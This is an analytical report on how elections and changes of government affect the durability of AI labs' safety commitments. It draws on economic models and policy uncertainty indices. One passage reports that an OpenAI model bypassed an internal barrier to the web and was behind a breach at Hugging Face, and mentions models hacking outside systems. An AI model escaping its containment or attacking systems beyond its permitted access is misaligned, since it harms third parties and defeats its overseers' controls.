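# Political Turnover and the Durability of AI Labs' Safety Commitments

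## What the commitments are and how political control has changed

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large general-purpose models that write, program and increasingly act on their own. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. Some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal as well as a security team, and one that knows a great deal of biology might help someone build a weapon. Since 2023 the companies have responded to these concerns by publicly promising to test models before release, protect them against theft, and in some cases hold a model back until the right safeguards exist.

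A safety commitment is an AI company's public statement of what it will or won't do to limit harm from its models. Governments have been involved in many of these commitments. US presidents in particular have asked companies to make them, issued orders to reinforce them, and cancelled their predecessors' orders.

Political turnover is a change in which party or leader controls a government or a chamber of its legislature. The US presidential election of 2024 brought a new president. The midterm elections of November 2026 brought a new majority in Congress under the same president, which also counts as turnover. Durability is how long a commitment stays in force, in substance as well as in wording, since a company can leave a commitment on its website for years after it has stopped following it.

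Elections are only one reason a lab may weaken a safety commitment. A rival may be catching up, the safeguard may have turned out to be too hard to build, or a new model may be able to do things nobody anticipated when the lab made the commitment. If a lab weakens a commitment in the same month as an election, the timing alone doesn't show that the election was the cause.

### Who can undo a safety policy

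Safety policies fall into four kinds according to who has the power to undo them: a company's own framework, a pledge to a government, an executive order or agency rule, and a statute. For judging durability, this grouping is more useful than one based on how strict the policies are or which risks they cover.

A company's own safety framework is the easiest commitment to change. Such a framework is a published document that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary and as "a living document". The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has also promised to publish each new version by the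 day it takes effect and to log what changed. This procedure is decent and makes quiet edits harder, but everyone with a part in it sits inside Anthropic or a body that Anthropic created, and no government has to agree. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current.

Labs make some pledges to governments as well as to the public. The most recent American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI). Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text, which is voluntary, though President Donald Trump called it "morally binding". The signers endorsed internal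 controls on what their models can do in areas such as biology, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices.

Franzen (2026) points out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the accord left room for later legislation but set up no regulator. Franzen also cites reporting by the news site Semafor that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated the language that became the text. A pledge of this kind has one more weak point than a company framework, because a company can drop either one, but the government that received the pledge can also stop asking about it.

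Yet presidents of both parties seem willing to use voluntary commitments, presumably because they give up little by doing so. Before the 2024 election, Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggested that a deregulatory second Trump administration might favor commitments like those Joe Biden's White House had obtained in 2023, which were not legally binding. That prediction looks right, since Trump's accord is a new pledge of the same type. Five of its six signers had also signed up in 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in July, and Nvidia in a second round that September.

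An executive order is a US president's written instruction to the executive branch, which that president or a later one can revoke alone. Trump's AI order of June 2026 gives some idea of how much depends on one person. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump signed it on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because of worries about a similar policy. The order set up a process through which the federal government can vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release. Newsday reported that participation is voluntary, so for the companies the order works much more like a pledge, which each can abandon by declining to take part.

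A president can impose legal duties on companies by executive order only where a statute grants the power. Biden's October 2023 order relied in part on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president authority over private industry for national defense. Agencies can also make binding rules under a statute, normally after public comment. These rules are somewhat harder to undo than an order because repealing one usually requires the same slow process.

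A statute is the hardest kind of commitment to undo. To repeal a federal one, both houses of Congress must agree and the president must sign, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. Courts can also strike a statute down. Brookings counted 298 bills bearing on AI since early 2017, but by mid-2024 Congress had passed no comprehensive law. The American example is therefore a state law, California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's legislature can repeal it, and Congress can preempt it by passing a federal law that overrides it.

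Anthropic explains in a footnote to its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It can rewrite the policy at any time without changing its obligations under California law.

None of this ranks the policies by how much good they do. A strict company framework may protect the public better than a weak statute for as long as the company follows the framework.

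### Three ways a commitment can fail

Formal withdrawal is the plainest way for a policy to end. Someone with the authority announces that the policy is no longer in force, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. Withdrawals are public and have a clear date, so they are easy to count, but counting only them will miss many policies that end in other ways.

A developer can also weaken a commitment while keeping its title, as Anthropic partly did with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to safeguards that would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of rivals from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its stated reason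 in the policy is that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also took on new duties, including regular public reports on risk. The new version is weaker on holding back when rivals do not, but whether it is weaker overall depends on how one weighs the added duties against the lost promise.

A company can also keep a commitment on paper without fully carrying it out. The known examples at Anthropic are small. In October 2024, looking back on its first year under the policy, the company listed a handful of lapses (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The second lapse matters more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which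 is surely true of the three-day delay. A greater concern is that outsiders know of these lapses because the company chose to describe them. Anthropic now promises to commission a third-party review about once a year, which will check whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether those procedures made the models safe.

A company can keep a safeguard in place and still have a model defeat it. Deutscher recalls OpenAI's August 2026 disclosure that one of its models had bypassed an internal barrier between it and the web. That model was behind a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. On that account, the bypass was an engineering failure and tells us little about the durability of OpenAI's commitments. But the distinction is not always clear. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before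 the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the episode looks less like purely an engineering failure.

### Changes in political control since 2023

The dates that matter most are few.

- **July 2023.** Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House under Joe Biden, Democrat. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
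- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **20 January 2025.** Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeds Biden and revokes the order the same day.
- **3 November 2026.** Democrats win control of both houses of Congress.
- **January 2027.** The new Congress takes its seats.
- **20 January 2029.** Trump's term ends.

By 4 December, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House of Representatives seats contested in November, with two races still uncalled, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). No party had won a House majority that large since the Democrats took 267 seats in 1990. The National's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reported after the last Senate contest, in Alaska, that Democrats will hold 56 seats in that chamber to the Republicans' 44.

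Even so, Trump is still president and has vowed to veto the bills of a Democratic Congress, the Associated Press reported in MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. For the next two years, enacting or repealing a federal AI statute will require either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

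Trump's executive orders stay in force because a midterm election does not by itself reverse executive policy. According to Franzen, Democrats do gain the power to investigate, bargain over spending, write bills and block the president's nominees. Their use of these powers may affect the AI companies. The Associated Press named Elon Musk, who signed the September accord, among the possible targets of investigation.

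The Associated Press attributed the result to high prices, the Iran war and worries about government corruption, and Franzen found no single Democratic mandate on AI in it. Reading the vote as a verdict on AI would therefore be a mistake, and a lab cannot learn from the election returns what the new majority will ask of it.

### The question

Political control may change again soon. In November 2028, Americans will elect a president, a new House and a third of the Senate. The Constitution bars Trump from another term, so a different president will take office by 20 January 2029, though which party will win is uncertain.

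The labs are making promises in the meantime. On 30 November 2026, four weeks after the midterms, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can choose to reverse it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for future legislation alongside the voluntary steps Anthropic has already taken toward them. In effect, he is asking Congress to turn voluntary commitments, the easiest kind of policy to undo, into law, the hardest kind to undo.

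Other labs and the officials who deal with them face the same choice of form. An official can accept a pledge this month or spend two years on a statute that may never pass. A lab can make a bold promise that it may have to abandon, or a modest one that it can keep under any president. Labs and governments must decide what to promise, and in what form, when political control may change again within about two years.

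## Why a possible change of government weakens promises: theory

Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how firms and officials behave when policy may soon change. They developed their models with oil prices, flood plains and toxic chemicals in mind, so applying them to AI labs takes some care. Four mechanisms from this work matter here. A firm may wait to see who wins an election before it spends money. A government or a firm may make a promise that is sensible at the time and later prefer not to keep it. Firms may restrain themselves to head off a law. Officials who expect to lose power may write rules that their successors will struggle to undo.

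### Waiting to see who wins

Suppose a lab is considering a $100 million safety investment, such as an auditing system designed around one proposed law, and could never recover the money once it was spent. An election is less than a year away. The system will be worth $180 million to the lab if the next government requires it and $60 million if not, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

If the lab builds the system now, it spends 100 for an expected value of 120, a net gain of 20, which by the usual rule of thumb is reason enough to build. If it waits a year, it can build only if the stricter side wins, for a gain of 80, and spend nothing if the other side wins. With even odds, the expected gain from waiting is 40, worth 36.4 today at a discount rate of 10%. That is about 16 more than the gain from building now, so the lab should wait unless a year's delay costs it more than that in some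 other way. This difference is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying a costly, irreversible decision until it knows more.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980, a working paper published as a journal article in 1983) gives the general rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected regret from acting now. Expected regret is the chance that the firm will learn next period that it made a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. The lab has a one-in-two chance of regretting a loss of 40, and avoiding that is worth 18.2 today. Waiting postpones an expected gain of 20 by a year, which costs 1.8. The net benefit of waiting is again 16.4. The rule applies even to investors who like risk.

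Possible good news affects the decision only by increasing the loss from delay. If the system's value under the stricter government rises from 180 to 280, the lab still waits, because waiting is worth about 82 and building now is worth 70. If instead its value under the other government falls from 60 to 20, the advantage of waiting more than doubles, from 16 to 36. So a government that wants labs to move early should focus more on what their safeguards will be worth if it loses than on rewarding them if it wins.

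With the original numbers, the usual rule of thumb is to build if the stricter side has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. But a lab that can wait should build before the election only if that chance is about 85% or higher.

Bernanke's example is an economy that imports energy and suddenly faces a cartel of exporters. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. Both earn more than idle money, yet for a time investors may buy neither, because they don't know whether the cartel will last. Once they are fairly sure it will, they invest heavily in energy-saving machines. A lab might likewise put off choosing between two compliance systems, each worth having, until it learns which party will write the rules.

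Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm will learn something soon. Bernanke notes that uncertainty does not delay investment if it is unlikely to be resolved shortly. An election resolves uncertainty on a known date, but only about who will govern. A lab that needs to know the text of a law may have to wait another year or two, or may decide that such a long delay is not worthwhile.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) works through a similar case with a widget factory. The factory costs $800 and earns $100 this year, then either $150 or $50 every year after that. Building at once is worth $300, and waiting a year is worth $386. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because it would lose more revenue by waiting than it could expect to save. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel) found that, under reasonable assumptions,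 a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

Some firms have to act without waiting, for instance when a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. AI labs do race each other, but mostly to release models. A rival's progress puts pressure on a lab to release its products sooner, but it isn't obvious that this pressure extends to adopting safeguards.

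Pindyck concludes that a government hoping to encourage investment may achieve more by being stable and credible than by offering tax incentives. But he admits that the theory was much more developed than the evidence, and that nobody knew how large these effects were. Economists have since tried to measure them, using newspaper-based indices of policy uncertainty and firms' spending around elections.

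The option-value argument applies to money that a lab cannot get back. A lab can publish a promise cheaply and revise it later, as Anthropic has done with its own policy, so option value gives the lab little reason to delay making one. But it does give the lab a reason to delay the spending needed to keep the promise.

### Promises that look worse when they fall due

A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can see that once enough houses stand there, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and then the government builds the dams.

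The example comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that such behavior is a general problem of policy. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but the planner will have good reason to abandon it later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

In the simplest version there are two periods. The government chooses policies p1 and p2, people choose actions x1 and x2, and everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, S. The early action x1 depends partly on p2, because people look ahead. By the second period, x1 lies in the past and the government can no longer affect it. A government that does its best from then on will choose p2 so that

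∂S/∂x2 · ∂x2/∂p2 + ∂S/∂p2 = 0

The plan that was best at the outset has a further term on the left-hand side:

∂x1/∂p2 · (∂S/∂x1 + ∂S/∂x2 · ∂x2/∂x1)

This extra term is the value of influencing people's early choices through what they expect. Once people have made those choices, the government has no reason to include the term. Similarly, a government promises patents so that people will invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain from letting everyone copy it.

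A government's promises can lack credibility even without an election. Kydland and Prescott assume a well-informed government whose aims stay the same. The problem arises, they argue, because nothing makes future policymakers consider how people's expectations of their choices affect decisions today. Political turnover makes the problem worse because a new administration may have different aims, and Kydland and Prescott note that such a change affects people's expectations at once.

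Suppose a government tells AI labs that it will spare them heavier regulation if they install expensive safeguards. Once the labs have paid for the safeguards, the government can impose the heavier regulation anyway. Labs that anticipate this will install fewer safeguards, and fewer still if they expect a different party to be in power when the promise has to be kept.

Kydland and Prescott wrote only about governments, but their logic also applies to firms. A pause commitment, for example, is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. The lab gains trust, recruits and perhaps gentler treatment as soon as it makes the promise. Suppose that two years later the model is ready but the safeguards are not. If the lab would lose 50 by pausing and only 20 in reputation by breaking the promise, it will break the promise. Outsiders who can estimate both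 numbers won't believe the promise in the first place.

A change of government can alter the penalty a lab expects for breaking a promise. Officials who care about the promise can punish the lab by holding hearings or withdrawing contracts, but their successors may not. On this account, the election may remove the lab's reason to keep a promise it already wanted to escape.

The usual remedy is a rule that constrains whoever must act later. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe one action in all circumstances from more flexible rules, under which policymakers decide in advance how to respond to different circumstances. A conditional commitment, such as a promise to pause only if rivals pause too, is of the flexible type. A lab that made this promise does not break it by carrying on when its rivals do, but a lab that adds the condition afterwards has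 changed its promise.

### Restraint to head off a law

Companies sometimes do more than the law requires in order to prevent stricter laws. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; journal version 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett turned this familiar idea into a model of firms that pollute.

The model has three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then sees these cuts and decides whether to take on the expense of organizing and lobbying for a law. If it does, the firms lobby in response, and the outcome is some level of compulsory cuts. In the last stage, the firms make and sell their goods.

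Because lobbying is expensive, firms can satisfy the public with less than a law would require. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and getting it passed would cost 30. Voluntary cuts worth a little over 70 are then enough to keep the public from lobbying. If getting the law passed would cost more than 100, the public won't lobby, so firms do nothing. If it would cost only 5, firms would have to offer cuts worth 95, and they may prefer to offer nothing and fight the law.

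Firms' voluntary effort is zero when the threat of a law is remote, rises as the threat grows, and may collapse when the threat is so strong that firms no longer expect to stop the law. The model contains no elections, but a new majority that sympathizes with the public would presumably have the same effect as lowering the cost of getting a law passed.

Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 toxic chemicals whose release was not regulated and found that total emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They used membership in conservation groups as a sign of how strong the threat of regulation was in each state. States with more members had lower emissions relative to the value of goods their factories shipped. The difference was modest, as one more member per thousand residents was associated with emissions about 5% below the national average. Membership may also reflect more than the threat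 of regulation, since people who join the Sierra Club may vote for stricter laws but may also avoid buying from polluters. There are no earlier emissions figures for comparison because a federal law had only just begun to require companies to publish them.

Firms also have trouble acting together, because each would like the others to make the cuts that prevent regulation. Maxwell and colleagues therefore find that firms can prevent regulation in more cases when they coordinate. This may be part of the appeal of joint pledges such as the September 2026 accord, in which every signer can see that its main rivals have signed too.

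The model assumes that voluntary effort is binding, for example because a firm has built cleaner machinery into its plant. This assumption fits AI badly, because most of what AI labs have promised is not binding in this sense. According to a footnote, non-binding effort has no strategic effect. If legislators understood that the promises weren't binding, the promises should do little to deter them from regulating, and labs would gain little by making them. Labs do make them, so either legislators take the promises more seriously than the model implies, or labs have other reasons for making them.

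Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, allows for the possibility that voluntary agreements are weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out anything stricter. On that view, a pledge to the White House might show only that Congress was unlikely to act. Pledges should cluster when a law is likely if labs make them to head it off, but when a law is unlikely if governments accept them as a substitute.

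The assumption that firms cannot undo their cuts also matters for durability, because it excludes the case where the threat recedes and firms break their promises. It is natural to extend the model by supposing that they would, and this is probably correct for promises that firms can withdraw without losing anything, but the toxic-chemicals evidence doesn't test it.

### Rules written for a hostile successor

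Officials know that they may lose power. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that they therefore protect their policies in advance, even though this makes the policies work less well, a practice known as policy insulation. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001), a working paper for a 2002 article, lists Moe's devices: detailed statutes that leave an agency little choice, staff with strong professional norms, limits on political oversight, a secure place in a friendly part of government, and a larger role for the courts.

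These devices work in the United States because the protections last as long as the statute that contains them, and federal statutes are hard to repeal. In a parliamentary system, the winning side usually controls both the executive and the legislature, so the next government can repeal the statute and its protections together.

Insulation makes an agency slower and more rigid. Moe wrote that the winners end up with designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone". For AI, the consequences could be severe. A statute that fixes a particular test for dangerous capabilities will make it harder for a hostile successor government to remove the test, but also harder for engineers to replace it with a better one.

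Moe treated political uncertainty as a constant, and de Figueiredo asks what happens when it varies. In the simpler of two games, each side has a fixed chance of winning each election, and the winner decides whether to scrap the other side's program. A side gets 1 when only its own program is running, 0 when only the other's is, and some amount b between 0 and 1 when both are. If each side spares the other's program only for as long as the other returns the favor, the truce holds when

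b ≥ 1 − d + d·m

where d is the weight each side puts on the next period compared with this one, and m is the stronger side's chance of winning. With d at 0.9 and even odds, b must be at least 0.55. If one side wins nine elections out of ten, b must be at least 0.91. So close competition can make policy more stable, because neither side can afford to start a war of repeals. A dominant side has much less to fear.

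In the other game, a side can insulate its program, which then survives for good but is worth only a fraction of its full value. If d is still 0.9, b is 0.5, and the opponent scraps whatever it can and does not insulate, a side with a one-in-ten chance of winning will insulate if its program would keep at least about 32% of its value, while a side with a nine-in-ten chance will insulate only if it would keep more than 95%. De Figueiredo says more generally that electorally weak groups are the most likely to insulate.

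This qualifies the common idea that uncertainty leads officials to lock in their policies. Even odds of holding power make it more likely that both sides insulate their policies when doing so has small drawbacks, but also that neither does when the drawbacks are large. Officials who have power now and expect to be without it for a long time have the strongest motive to insulate. Consistent with this, Feinstein and Nou later found in *Strategic Subdelegation* that political appointees hand more authority to civil servants who share their views, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over.

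Officials can insulate a lenient policy from their successors as easily as a strict one. A government that wants light rules for AI could support a federal statute that preempts state laws, and the next government would find that statute as hard to repeal as any other.

### Before an election that may bring stricter rules

The mechanisms' predictions differ most clearly in the months before an election. Option value suggests that a lab will put off expensive safeguards until it knows the result, whereas the threat of regulation suggests that it will do more now, where legislators can see. Time inconsistency suggests that outsiders should discount whatever the lab promises in these months, since it may change its mind if the stricter side loses. A lenient government that expects defeat also has reason to lock in lenient rules before it leaves office. If it succeeds, the election matters less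 to the labs, and they have less reason to wait or to appease anyone.

The worked example shows how the first two effects compete. Waiting was worth about 16 more than building at once, so if building early would lead to a milder law worth more than 16 to the lab, it should build now. The largest labs should be the most likely to act early, because one of the top half-dozen might be able to change a national law by itself, which a small company can hardly expect to do.

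The type of effort also matters. A promise is visible, costs little and leaves the lab free to change course, while a security system designed for one particular law is expensive, hard for outsiders to see and hard to adapt. A lab facing a stricter government might well promise more and postpone the spending. Researchers would then conclude that the threat had made the lab more careful if they counted only its published commitments, or less careful if they looked only at its budget.

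The predictions change after the election. If the stricter side wins, option value implies that labs will quickly spend more on whatever the new government will require, while the threat model implies that they may drop voluntary measures that can no longer prevent a law. If the more lenient side wins, both imply that labs will do less. A cutback after a deregulatory victory is therefore weak evidence about why labs behave as they do, because almost every mechanism predicts it. Labs' behavior in the year before an election is more informative.

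### What the models leave out

Each model treats a firm as a single actor that maximizes profit. Some people who run AI labs say they want safety for its own sake, and if they mean it, the calculation changes. Suppose the lab in the first example values its safeguard by an extra 30 whoever wins, so that it is worth 210 if the government requires it and 90 if not. Building now and waiting are then each worth 50. If the lab values the safeguard any more than that, it builds before the election, even though the safeguard would still be worth slightly less than it costs without a legal requirement.

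Staff can have a similar effect. If researchers would leave a lab that dropped its commitments, dropping them would hurt the lab under any government. Maxwell and colleagues mention employee satisfaction among several other motives for self-regulation and then set them aside. Innes and Sam (2008) list more, including avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and inspections, and bringing about standards that hurt a firm's rivals more than the firm itself. Most of these motives have little to do with who governs, so a lab that acts on them should change less after an election than the models predict.

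The models are also of little use for explaining surprises within a term, such as Trump's change of mind before the AI order of June 2026. They do not cover sudden advances in AI capabilities, which may affect how hard a promise is to keep far more than a change of party does.

### Predictions to test

- Before a close election, labs delay expensive safeguards that pay off only under one side's rules. They do not delay safeguards that are useful whoever wins, such as protection against the theft of their models. If both kinds slow down equally, something other than option value is probably responsible.
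- Visible voluntary commitments increase as a strict law becomes more likely, then level off or fall once the law looks certain. If commitments cluster when no law is in prospect, Lyon's account fits better.
- Labs weaken a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, for instance shortly before an important release, even if nothing has changed in politics. A sympathetic government makes this easier but does not set the date.
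- Officials who expect a long spell out of power write the most detailed and least flexible rules, and write many of them near the end of their term.
- Commitments that a lab's leaders or staff value for their own sake change little when the government does.

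## What policy uncertainty indices measure and find

According to the option-value argument, firms should put off irreversible spending while policy is in doubt. Nobody can observe this doubt directly, so economists testing the argument usually estimate the level of doubt in a given month by counting newspaper articles.

Policy uncertainty means doubt about who will make policy, what they will decide and when, and what effects their decisions will have. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) introduced the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index to track it, and Bloomberg and Reuters now carry the index for their clients. Many later indices, including one for AI, are based on its method.

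### How the EPU index works

The US index covers ten large newspapers from January 1985 onward, among them the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, USA Today and the Miami Herald. An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three sets:

- "economic" or "economy"
- "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

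Variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count.

A raw count would rise whenever newspapers printed more articles, so Baker and colleagues divide each newspaper's count by the number of articles it published that month. They then divide this share by that newspaper's standard deviation from 1985 to 2009, so that a newspaper whose coverage varies more does not dominate the index. Finally, they average across the ten newspapers and rescale the result so that its mean for 1985 to 2009 is 100.

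For example, suppose that in one month newspaper A publishes 4,000 articles, of which 12 qualify, and newspaper B publishes 2,000, of which 10 qualify. The shares are 0.30% and 0.50%. Dividing them by standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.25 percentage points gives standardized values of 3 for A and 2 for B, with a mean of 2.5. If that mean was 1.25 over the base period, the index for the month is 100 × 2.5 / 1.25 = 200. B has the higher share but adds less to the index because its share normally varies more. Four more qualifying articles among A's 4,000 would raise the index to 240.

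Baker and colleagues chose the six policy terms by testing about 32,000 combinations of 15 terms that often appear in articles about policy uncertainty. They kept the combination with the lowest combined error rate when compared with human readers. They left out "tax" because it brought in too many irrelevant articles, such as one about bonds that mentioned tax-exempt securities.

### Checking the index against human readers

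The human readers, students at the University of Chicago, used a 65-page manual to mark whether each of 12,009 articles published between 1900 and 2012 discussed economic policy uncertainty. A quarterly index for 1985 to 2012 based on their judgments has a correlation of 0.86 with the computer-generated index.

Some of this agreement comes from the design, because the students read only articles that already contained the words for the economy and uncertainty, and both indices use the same computer count of such articles. The comparison therefore mainly tests the policy terms. Political bias appears to be a minor problem, since an index from the five most Republican-leaning newspapers has a correlation of 0.92 with one from the five most Democratic-leaning.

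The method does worse on individual articles. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) applies it to six Polish newspapers, and reviewers confirmed only 70.2% of the articles it flagged. In *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), Hartley tested the original word lists on the articles that the Chicago students had labeled. The lists caught just 45% of those the students had marked as being about policy uncertainty, while a language model that Hartley trained on the students' judgments caught 82%.

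Hartley also built monthly indices for 2006 to 2012, using articles the language models had not seen in training. The word-list index correlated with the students' judgments at only 0.24, compared with 0.70 or more for the language models. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.86, which is quarterly and covers a longer period. But they suggest that the word-list index is better at identifying years of high uncertainty than months, which matters for studying the weeks around an election.

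The students also recorded what the uncertainty was about. Of the articles they marked, 10% discussed who would make policy, 68% what the policy would be or when it would come, and 47% its effects, with some covering more than one. The share that discussed who would make policy tripled in presidential election years. Baker and colleagues also studied 62 national elections in their 12 countries and found that the index was about 17% higher in the month of the vote, and slightly higher still if the result was close. So the index rises when political turnover is possible, but it mostly reflects doubt about policy itself.

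### What follows when the index rises

Baker and colleagues tested whether policy uncertainty affects firms by checking whether those with more government business cut back more than others when the index rises. Makers of guided missiles and space vehicles get 78% of their revenue from the federal government, shipbuilders 15%, and most other industries very little. The comparison controls for permanent differences between firms and for anything that affects all firms in the same quarter.

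When the policy uncertainty index rises, firms that earn more of their revenue from the government cut investment more. The estimated effect on a firm's investment rate is −0.032 multiplied by the change in the logarithm of the index and by the firm's share of government revenue. Between 2006 and 2012 the index rose by 135%, or 0.856 in logarithms. For a firm that earns a quarter of its revenue from the government, the investment rate therefore falls by 0.032 × 0.856 × 0.25, or about 0.68 percentage points. The median firm's quarterly investment is 4.2% of its plant and equipment, so this is a drop of about one-sixth. Annual employment growth at the same firm shows a one-time fall of 4.6 percentage points. Sales show no significant fall, which fits the option-value argument, since a firm that postpones a new factory can keep selling what the old one makes.

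So far, policy has affected most AI labs more through actual or threatened rules than through government purchases, so banks are a better comparison than missile makers. Baker and colleagues built separate indices for 11 categories of policy, including financial regulation. Their estimates imply that when the financial regulation index doubles, expected share-price volatility at financial firms rises by about 10%, but quarterly investment rates fall by only a little over 0.1 percentage points. The effect on employment is not statistically significant. If labs behave like banks, uncertainty about regulation may affect their valuations well before it affects their spending.

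To study the whole economy, Baker and colleagues used a vector autoregression, which predicts several economic series from their own recent values and one another's. They traced what usually follows an unexpected rise in the index equal to its actual increase between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012. At their lowest points, investment is down by about 6%, industrial production by 1.1% and employment by 0.35%. Results for the 12 countries together are similar.

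### Does the economy cause the uncertainty?

In these economy-wide estimates, policy uncertainty may be a symptom of a slump, because governments improvise when the economy is weak. In late 2008, for example, Lehman Brothers collapsed, Congress argued over a bank rescue, and the EPU index jumped. The index could therefore predict falling investment even if policy uncertainty caused none of it.

Baker and colleagues accept that uncertainty may harm the economy directly, that bad economic news may raise uncertainty, which then adds to the harm, or that the index may only reflect bad news that other statistics miss. When they added a survey of consumer sentiment to their model, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by a third or a half, depending on which series they allowed to move first. A good part of what the index predicts therefore overlaps with general pessimism.

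Hartley's work adds to this concern. Between 1900 and 1950, stock returns were lower in months when the original index rose. This relationship disappeared when Hartley used articles that the language models had selected more accurately, and returned only when the index was limited to articles with a negative tone. It also weakened as Hartley used stricter criteria for counting articles, which removed much of the coverage of war and foreign affairs. At least in that period, investors seem to have reacted more to alarming news, some of it about war, than to policy uncertainty itself.

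The main reply is the evidence from firms. A recession affects every firm in the same quarter, so comparing firms removes whatever is common to them all. If anything, firms that sell to the government should suffer less than other firms in a recession, because the government keeps buying. The result also holds after controlling for forecasts of government purchases and for general stock-market volatility. This is a good reply, but it applies to a small group of industries and is little help in estimating the effect on the whole economy.

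### Evidence from climate policy

Another way to answer the objection is to look for changes in uncertainty that the economy did not cause. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* for US climate policy, which has swung back and forth with the presidency. They first built an index from four newspapers, using longer word lists drawn from specialist climate reporting. Its correlation with the EPU index is only 0.36.

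They then listed 146 events between 1985 and 2019 that changed uncertainty about climate policy and arose mainly for climate-related, political or ideological reasons. For each event, they counted the climate policy articles published that day and the next, and subtracted the number published over the previous two days. They also marked whether the event tightened policy, loosened it or did neither, and removed the part of this change in coverage that the direction could explain. They used the remainder as their estimate of how much each event raised or lowered uncertainty.

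Two events show why the direction of policy and the degree of uncertainty need separate treatment. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan, Barack Obama's main rule on power-plant emissions. In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. Both moves loosened policy, but the court's decision lowered uncertainty because it made the near future clearer, while the withdrawal raised it because nobody knew whether it would last.

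Gavriilidis and colleagues use this series as an instrument, meaning a variable that shifts uncertainty but should have no other connection to the state of the economy. Economic and financial data did not help to predict the series, which is consistent with that assumption. They find that a 50% rise in climate policy uncertainty, roughly the increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle, lowers output by 0.5% and private investment by about 2%. Among listed companies, investment falls by 2% and research and development spending by 1.6%. A company cuts investment by a further 0.8% for each standard deviation that its exposure to climate change rises above its own usual level.

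This is the group's best evidence that policy uncertainty itself holds back investment. Controlling for changes of administration and for partisan conflict barely changes the estimates, so they don't simply reflect a new government arriving with new policies.

Oil, gas, mining and utility companies responded differently, cutting research sharply but investing more, at least in the short term. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that these companies may have hurried to finish polluting projects before stricter rules arrived. Similarly, an AI lab that expects tighter rules after an election might rush to train or release a model first. The climate results are a reason to watch for this, but they are not evidence that any lab has done it.

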